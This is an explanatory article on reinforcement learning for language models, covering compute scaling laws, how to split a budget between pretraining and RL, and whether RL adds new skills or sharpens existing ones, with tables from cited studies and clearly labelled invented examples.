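Some bits are also more useful than others. Ord notes that much of the information in web text has little use, such as the exact wording of a hastily written comment, whereas success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task. Patel adds that web text may describe how to do something without showing the reasoning that would help a model correct its own mistakes. But he argues that reinforcement learning can obtain these more valuable bits efficiently only when the model already succeeds fairly often.

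Shannon information, the kind measured by entropy, also differs from information that a particular model can use. A well-encrypted book contains a lot of Shannon information, but a model without the key can learn almost nothing from it. More training on familiar information can still be useful. In the one-problem experiment, the program only checked for the answer 12.8, so an ideal learner that knew how the program worked could have identified the whole reward rule after one success. But the model's test scores kept improving over more than a million further episodes, because it had to change how it worked through problems as well as find out which answer earned a reward.

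The ceiling of about one bit per episode applies to ordinary policy-gradient training, which doesn't teach a model to predict what it observes. For example, when an agent runs a command and sees an unexpected error, the error message contains information that this training doesn't teach it to predict. Thinking Machines notes that a model could learn much more from each episode if it were trained to predict its observations. Patel makes a similar point about an experienced entrepreneur, who learns far more from running a company than whether it succeeded.

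Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has succeeded despite its low information efficiency because developers use it to teach narrow skills in depth. He expects it to produce fewer unplanned improvements in other subjects than pretraining did. Olmo 3's uneven gains partly fit this view, but the largest were on tests that resembled its training tasks, so they don't show how broadly the same amount of training would improve a model if the tasks were more varied.

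## What does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

More reinforcement learning compute raises scores, but with diminishing returns. In the middle of a run, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. The gains then shrink as the score nears a ceiling, which depends on the model, the training problems and the details of the algorithm. At that point, a larger model or better settings may help more than further training.

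It is less clear how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In small chess-playing models, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, but nobody has published a comparable test on large language models. Researchers also disagree about whether developers can afford to keep scaling up reinforcement learning.

### The sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores depend on reinforcement learning compute. Most of their runs trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The average success rate R followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

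R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped on a chart with a logarithmic scale for compute.

Here are three invented recipes that all start at 0.30:

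| GPU-hours | Recipe 1: A = 0.70, B = 1, C_mid = 10,000 | Recipe 2: A = 0.70, B = 2, C_mid = 10,000 | Recipe 3: A = 0.80, B = 1, C_mid = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20,000 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

With recipe 1, going from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds 6.7 points. The next 80,000 hours add 9.7 points, or about 1.2 per 10,000 hours, and the 900,000 after that add only 3.2. Recipe 3 scores lower than recipe 1 until about 110,000 hours, then overtakes it because its ceiling is higher. A developer who compared the two after 20,000 hours would choose the wrong one for a long run.

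Khatri and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first half of a run and predicting the rest. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. At 2,048 episodes per step, that is about 15 million episodes, or roughly 18 passes through the training problems. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score leveled off near 65%.

A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same run. It predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the hours between 1,500 and 50,000. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 74%, while the sigmoid still gave 64.5%.

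The model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, according to the fitted sigmoid, so the second half of the run added about 5% of the possible gain. The estimated maximum gain applies to one model on one fixed set of problems, so it doesn't show what the same compute would have achieved with new problems.

### What raises the ceiling

Some changes to the standard recipe raised the fitted ceiling but needed much more compute to pay off:

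| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer responses (up to 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 episodes instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below two points as noise. Longer responses and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to the ceiling. Small batches looked better at first but then fell behind.

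Model size made the biggest difference. Scout, the larger model, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That comparison excludes pretraining, which would have taken more compute for Scout.

Seemingly minor details also affected the fitted ceiling. The software that generates episodes and the software that updates the model give slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the update uses the ratio between them. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing the loss used in *DAPO* with one called CISPO also raised it considerably. The *DAPO* loss ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction the update favours, whereas CISPO limits the token's weight but still lets the model learn from it.

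Other choices mainly affected speed. One was loading new weights into the episode generators without stopping them, as Olmo 3's developers did. Three ways of scaling the advantages gave similar results. With the batch size fixed, it also mattered little whether the model tried many problems eight times each or fewer problems 32 times each.

It is not always clear which group a choice belongs in. In their abstract, Khatri and colleagues list the curriculum and the method of overlapping generation with training among the choices that mainly affect speed. Yet in their experiments, dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling, and they write in their appendix that the overlap method also affects the ceiling.

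Many of these comparisons used runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so the ceilings were extrapolated. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within two points of each other, and the versions differed mostly in speed. A poor choice that holds back a fragile recipe may therefore do little harm to a robust one.

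A good recipe also has to stay stable long enough to reach its ceiling. Training tended to break down when 10% to 15% of responses hit the length limit, which is why the GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. More compute can then make the model worse, which the sigmoid law doesn't describe.

The law also predicts scores only on problems like those in training. With small batches, scores on separate tests stopped improving while the success rate on problems held out from the training set kept rising. Khatri and colleagues observed that the two generally rise together, but did not establish a law that predicts scores on new kinds of problems.

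### The log-linear law

Several studies in 2026 used a simpler formula:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. This log-linear law has no ceiling. It approximates the middle of the sigmoid, where the curve is nearly straight, and it suits runs that stop too early to show where the score would level off.

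For recipe 1 above, the straight line through the midpoint has a slope of 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 20,000 GPU-hours, the line and the sigmoid both give 0.57. At 40,000, the line gives 0.64 and the sigmoid 0.62, a gap that noise could easily hide. At 100,000, the line gives 0.73, which is above the ceiling, while the sigmoid gives 0.66.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on real runs. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Within the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average.

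With the extra steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run with added coding problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics tests than for coding and planning tests. A good fit over a short run is therefore poor evidence that gains will continue. The mathematics run may also have a ceiling, but one still too far away for the curve to have bent.

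Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model of learning, in which reinforcement learning shifts probability towards strategies that work. Both laws are accurate over a limited range in this model, which helps explain why researchers can fit either. The derivation covers only a single training prompt, so it doesn't justify extrapolating either law far beyond the data.

### Pretraining or reinforcement learning?

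Both laws assume a fixed pretrained model. A developer dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning also needs to know how pretraining changes the returns to reinforcement learning. Testing this properly requires many complete training runs, which is very expensive for large language models.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess so that the runs would take a manageable amount of compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, the model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

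They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning amounts, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in unseen games, closely predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as reinforcement learning compute increased. The loss predicted puzzle scores from before reinforcement learning less well.

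More pretraining also made reinforcement learning more productive. The points gained per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues combined the two findings in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is reinforcement learning compute. The function f gives the score at the reference amount of compute, and g gives the points added by each tenfold increase.

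When the total compute budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because a weak model gained too little from reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The formula suggests that the share also rises with model size, from about 20% when a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28% when a 680-million-parameter model is the best choice.

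A simplified calculation shows what has to change for the best share to rise. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds P points and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds Q. With a fixed total, the score is highest when reinforcement learning gets the share

Q / (P + Q)

If P and Q never changed, the best share would be the same for every budget. A best share of 5% means a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth 19 times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. At 32%, it is worth about twice as much. In the chess models, returns to pretraining diminished while returns to reinforcement learning improved with more pretraining tokens, and both changes raise the best share.

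The best split also depended on how Shen and colleagues measured success. Reinforcement learning clearly improved pass@1, but pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for further pretraining could raise pass@16 more. A developer who can run 16 attempts and check them might therefore prefer to give reinforcement learning a smaller share of the compute.

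Changes in the probabilities the models assign to moves help explain the difference. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely after SFT. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also raised the probability of wrong moves on some hard puzzles, which makes repeated attempts less useful.

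Shen and colleagues checked whether the pattern held outside chess, using a one-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining, then gave each the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher scores after reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

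This supports the link between the stages but not a particular division of the budget, since the check used one model size and did not search for the best split. Loss and token count also changed together during a single pretraining run, so the check can't separate their effects. Shen and colleagues caution against applying their chess figures to language models. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each puzzle has one solution that a program can check exactly.

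Their percentages also measure arithmetic operations, not time. They estimate ten operations per parameter for each reinforcement learning token, compared with six in pretraining. As with Olmo 3, reinforcement learning that used 32% of the arithmetic would take more than 32% of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The chess results suggest that the best share for reinforcement learning at one compute budget may be wrong at another, but they don't show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used too little.

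### Dividing the reinforcement learning budget

Within reinforcement learning, a developer can spend compute on a larger model, on generating more attempts, on more updates or on better feedback. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared these uses under fixed budgets. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on mathematics problems. They measured the share of compute that went to updates:

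ρ = C_update / (C_search + C_update + C_feedback)

C_search is the compute for generating attempts, and C_feedback is the compute for models that score them. With the 3-billion-parameter model and simple rule-based rewards, training rewards were often highest when about 72% of compute went to updates. With a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution, the best share was about 44%. The process reward model used part of the budget, so the lower share doesn't mean the model needed less learning.

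A larger model uses more compute for every token, so the same budget buys fewer attempts and updates. Wilhelm and Kao found that the best model size depended on the goal and on how they divided the rest of the compute. Final answers were usually most accurate with the largest share for updates, while a judge scored the reasoning highest at a middle setting.

These figures are a weak guide to large runs. The best final-answer scores under the five kinds of reward ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test problems, and chance alone produces a typical error of about two points on a test of that size. The model also made only two attempts at each problem. With a pass-or-fail reward, at least half of these pairs would give no signal on average, so results might differ with the groups of 16 attempts that many developers use. Wilhelm and Kao do not claim that any single split is best.

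The split between generation and updates also depends on the unit of measurement. By the operation counts in the chess study, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. A run that trains once on every token it generates, with no other models involved, therefore uses 75% of its operations for updates. Yet generation took most of the energy in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and it cost Xiaomi about as much as updating did. A developer therefore can't divide a fixed number of processors between the two tasks using operation counts alone.

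### The dispute over returns

A developer can also improve a reasoning model's results by letting it write more tokens for each answer, which increases inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that adding reinforcement learning compute gives much poorer returns than adding inference compute. He relied mainly on two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

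On a logarithmic scale, the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 showed a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Taken literally, the two charts imply factors of about 4,300 and 7,400 for going from 20% to 80%, so Ord's estimate is rounded up, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

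Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small share of training compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord also estimated that matching the gain from one main GPT generation to the next would require a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. That estimate combines his ratio with separate rough estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, so its error could be very large.

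In his October essay, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. In a November 2025 version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a further increase of 10 or 100 times and perhaps "another jump or two" in reasoning ability. He sees the slow improvement as consistent with his argument that each episode provides little information.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence is thin. Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts without compute figures, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. His November version partly answers this by including a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked. But the charts cover few models, and the training curves cover only AIME.

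Better algorithms could also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If the slope of Ord's line doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. However, Epoch AI also notes that the comparison used far less compute than o1 and o3. The sigmoid law is another reason for caution, because its slope changes along the curve. For recipe 1 above, the slope falls from 23 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10,000 GPU-hours to about 8 at 100,000.

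Epoch AI also disputes that high inference costs will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. After allowing for the price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though part of that fall may come from smaller models that do better on benchmarks than in other work.

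Falling costs are a good answer to Ord's worry that inference will stay expensive. They don't show that reinforcement learning itself scales well, since cheaper hardware and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones also reduce costs. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often more efficient when a model can already solve a task by working longer. It adds that reinforcement learning can let a model solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, largely by teaching it to use longer outputs productively.

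Comparing the two slopes directly is somewhat misleading, because part of the gain from longer answers depends on earlier reinforcement learning. Returns may also be much higher on tasks that a developer has only just begun to train on. Epoch AI says much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into new areas beyond mathematics and coding. Even within coding, Xiaomi's run added 14 points on long software-engineering tasks, so a shallow slope on competition mathematics may not hold for other kinds of work.

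## Does reinforcement learning add skills or bring out existing ones?

In most published experiments, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Some models also learn to solve problems that they failed a thousand times in a row before the training, mostly on tasks where they were weak to begin with. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a new skill, partly because they measure skill in different ways.

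The answer affects how a developer should divide its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more likely, a fairly short run might be enough, and the rest of the compute might do more good in pretraining. But even then a short run may not be enough, because raising a success rate from 1% to 90% can take a great many episodes. If reinforcement learning builds skills the base model lacks, long runs on hard problems are easier to justify.

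### How pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

Most of the evidence comes from pass@k at a large k, which researchers use to estimate the range of problems a model can solve, or its coverage. Training can improve a model's first attempt and reduce its coverage at the same time, as in this invented case with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
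|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 98% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 53% |

With one attempt, the trained model's success rate is more than three times the untrained model's. The untrained model overtakes it at seven attempts. With 64 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model usually fails problem B. *RL Excursions* calls this pattern "sharpening" and uses "expansion" for a rise in pass@k at large k.

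The trained model can still solve problem B, but would need about 4,600 attempts for a 99% chance of success. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could have a true success rate of almost 0.3%, so pass@k can't prove that a skill is absent. In this debate, "new" usually means that a solution went from extremely rare to reasonably common.

### Evidence for bringing out existing skills

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained by reinforcement learning without SFT. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts on every mathematics test. The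 pattern was the same for programming and visual reasoning.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model could get some right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could judge six problems for each model, and found at least one valid solution to five from the base model and to four from the trained one. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes.

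They also followed a Qwen2.5-7B model through 450 steps of GRPO on harder competition problems:

| Steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on test problems. The next 300 raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The training set had only 2,000 problems, and at 128 prompts per step the model went through it about 29 times. Its score on the training problems kept climbing while its test score nearly stalled, which suggests overfitting. A long run on fresh problems might turn out differently, so these results are not strong evidence for keeping runs short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether further scaling could overtake the base model.

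Lost variety explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample randomly enough to match the variety of the base model's output, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 attempts per prompt instead of eight also helped a little. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

By contrast, SFT on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k clearly above the base model's at every k tested. This supports the idea that a model learns new ways of reasoning more easily from a teacher than from its own attempts.

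Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the base model could already produce all the reasoning of the trained one. Part of their evidence is that the trained model's responses to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave their tokens high probability on average. But an average over every token can hide a rare but decisive step. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. Reducing one token's probability to 0.01% raises the perplexity only to 1.12, although the base model would then take that step once in 10,000 attempts.

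*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect of reinforcement learning back to the pretraining data. The researchers pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text, including three sets of solved problems with recognisable formats, two with solutions in code and one with solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models on grade-school problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

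During its first pass through the reinforcement learning problems, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched to giving nearly all its answers in the format of TinyGSM, one of the code sets. Its accuracy also rose fastest during that pass. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in another format and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

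Reinforcement learning sometimes favoured a less accurate format. One model first wrote 62% of its answers in the other code format and 28% in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's during training. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other format in pretraining, the resulting model settled on that format and ended up less accurate, even though its TinyGSM-format answers had been more accurate at the start.

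Choosing a format doesn't explain all the improvement, because a model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved. Some of the 1-billion-parameter models got better at harder problems too, and one rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH500 after training on grade-school problems. But the largest gains were in models that had seen similar competition problems in pretraining, so reinforcement learning may still have been making existing abilities more reliable. The gains from random rewards on Qwen models fit this explanation.

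### Longer training and new combinations

Part of the argument that reinforcement learning adds skills comes from longer training. Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by NVIDIA researchers, as finding that prolonged reinforcement learning broadened coverage. They add that substantial gains generally appear where the base model's coverage was low. These findings don't contradict the 450-step experiment, which used a small set of problems from a field where the base model already had fairly high coverage.

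A model could also acquire a new skill by combining old ones. It may be able to apply functions f and g separately, yet fail to compute f(g(x)), where the output of g becomes the input of f. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), they showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine elementary skills it already has.

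A model that has learned two skills can't necessarily combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one of the skills. If success at each skill were independent, such a model should solve about half the problems that need both. But the models almost always failed to transfer the skills to the combined problems. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

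*Select and Improve* tested reinforcement learning on chains of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. After SFT that included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model on chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in the SFT data, it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part alone. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason for the failure is that a model that never completes a chain gets no reward to learn from.

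The choice of training problems also matters. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested models on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% after training on pairs, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills involved, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for the combined tasks.

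Pass@k can miss this kind of learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution was represented as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and produced correct solutions with new tree shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

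These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a skill to longer or differently arranged problems, but there is less evidence that it can discover a completely new method. The experiments also suggest that training on isolated skills may teach a model few new ways to combine them, however many episodes it uses.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tested whether narrowing comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the SFT that usually precedes it. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They then trained copies of each checkpoint with reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning run used 512 prompts per step and 32 attempts per prompt, and continued until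 performance stopped improving.

Direct reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. Applied after 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K, the grade-school math test, from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it roughly matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model was given no worked solutions during post-training.

Reinforcement learning's effect on coverage depended on whether it came before or after SFT. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. When reinforcement learning came first, both scores rose. The researchers suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined them, whereas a model without SFT had to find its own.

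On the later checkpoints, though, pass@32 was about the same after direct reinforcement learning, after SFT alone, and after both, so SFT did not leave the model with worse coverage overall. SFT seems to have produced gains that reinforcement learning would otherwise have produced, which left the second stage less room to expand coverage. SFT also lowered the average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

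Direct reinforcement learning helped less reliably on weak checkpoints and hard problems. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed depending on the random seed, and the published scores come from the successful ones. In one failed run, the reward on training problems looked almost the same as in a successful run, but pass@1 on the test hardly improved and pass@32 fell. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning stayed behind SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

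More suitable pretraining narrowed that gap. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning made direct reinforcement learning much more effective on MATH. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the amount it gained from reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning tended to have a higher pass@k afterwards. So even where reinforcement learning expands coverage, the result depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

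The researchers also applied both methods at every step and averaged the two updates. This gave the highest pass@32 of the methods that used one worked solution per problem, and it preserved scores outside mathematics. Pass@1 was lower than with direct reinforcement learning or SFT alone, so the method is better suited to a developer who can check several attempts than to one who needs a good first answer.

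These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yue and colleagues, who found narrowing even without SFT. One possible reason is that *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tested k only up to 32, while many of the earlier crossings appeared only at larger values. The Qwen base models may also have seen question-and-answer data during pretraining, which could act like an early form of SFT. But the new model's pretraining mix also included some instruction data, so any such difference would be one of degree.

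### Tasks where coverage grows or shrinks

In an October 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues tested larger models with more attempts per question. They compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a copy trained on mathematics for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million episodes, and sampled 1,024 responses per question from each model. The tests included GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; CodeContests, a programming test; and BoxNet, which requires a plan for moving boxes to their targets.

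| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Pass@1 rose on every test, but coverage moved in both directions. The fall on GPQA-Diamond means little because its questions are multiple-choice, and with four options, random guessing would include the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. The AIME changes are also weak evidence, since neither is statistically significant. On AIME 2024, the trained model failed to solve two problems that the base model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, it solved two problems that the base model had not,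 one 24 times and the other once.

The change in coverage at N attempts is the average over all problems of

(1 − p)ᴺ − (1 − q)ᴺ

where p is the success rate on a problem before training and q the rate afterwards. At 1,024 attempts, raising a success rate from 20% to 90% adds almost nothing, because the model already solved the problem. Raising it from 0.01% to 1% adds about 90 points on that problem. Pass@1024 therefore depends mostly on problems that one of the two models almost never solves, which can be a small part of a test.

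Some of the gains and losses are too large to be chance. Gemma-3-12B-IT failed one BoxNet problem in all 1,024 attempts before mathematics training and solved it in 749 afterwards. Its coverage on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. After training on both mathematics and programming, the Qwen model never solved a CodeContests problem that its base had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, because all its programs were too slow.

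These results also show that narrowing doesn't depend only on whether SFT came first. The Qwen model lost coverage on MATH500 without a separate SFT stage before reinforcement learning, while the Gemma model, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained coverage on BoxNet. Low initial coverage better predicts where coverage will expand, though this is partly because a model with 98% coverage has little room to improve.

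Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the methods that the Qwen base model and its mathematics-trained version used on 240 questions. In samples of up to 16 responses per question, the base model used an average of 3.24 distinct methods and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Many of these methods may not have been new, since a method the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from a set of 16 responses 44% of the time.

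Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage can grow or shrink when reinforcement learning only changes how often a model chooses among existing strategies, so an increase in coverage doesn't prove that the model has gained a new one. But their mathematical model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show that real training never creates new ones. The chess results, in which reinforcement learning sometimes promoted unlikely moves, could also come from using existing strategies differently.

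### The largest systems, and a decisive test

These experiments used models with between 150 million and 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with short, checkable answers. Many of the runs had few training steps, but some had many episodes. Cheng and colleagues used 1.6 million, about twice the estimate for Xiaomi's much larger model. The tasks in these small studies were shorter and less varied than those in a run like Xiaomi's, where an agent can try something, see the result and change its plan. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction might let a model learn things it did not learn in pretraining.

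The largest systems probably show both effects. Their developers usually apply reinforcement learning after extensive SFT, so some narrowing on familiar problems seems likely. But they also use it for long tasks that the model rarely completes, where the smaller studies suggest coverage would increase most. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* explicitly leaves open whether its results hold at the scale of the largest models.

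A decisive test would need a large model with known pretraining data, so that researchers could check whether the data already contained a solution. It would also need problems that a model can't solve by guessing, and a check of the reasoning as well as the answer. The base model should get good prompts, or researchers may mistake a formatting failure for a missing skill.

If a model never solves a problem in n attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 attempts. Testing 100 problems this way would take three million attempts before training starts, more than many reinforcement learning runs use in total.

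Researchers could then train four copies of the model, each with the same amount of compute. The first would get more pretraining, and the second would go straight to reinforcement learning on a steady supply of new problems. The other two would get SFT before reinforcement learning, one on solutions to the problems used in reinforcement learning and the other on solutions to different problems. If only the copy that had seen solutions to the reinforcement learning problems lost coverage, that would support the explanation in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. To decide how long to train, they would also need to test each copy at several points in training, with several random seeds, on problems that require combinations absent from its training.

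## Why is a small shift not enough for a deployed model?

A deployed model has to behave well with very few failures in many different situations, including ones its developer never thought of. A thousand examples can make a base model sound like an assistant without making it this reliable. The good behaviour also has to survive later training, which shouldn't damage the model's other abilities.

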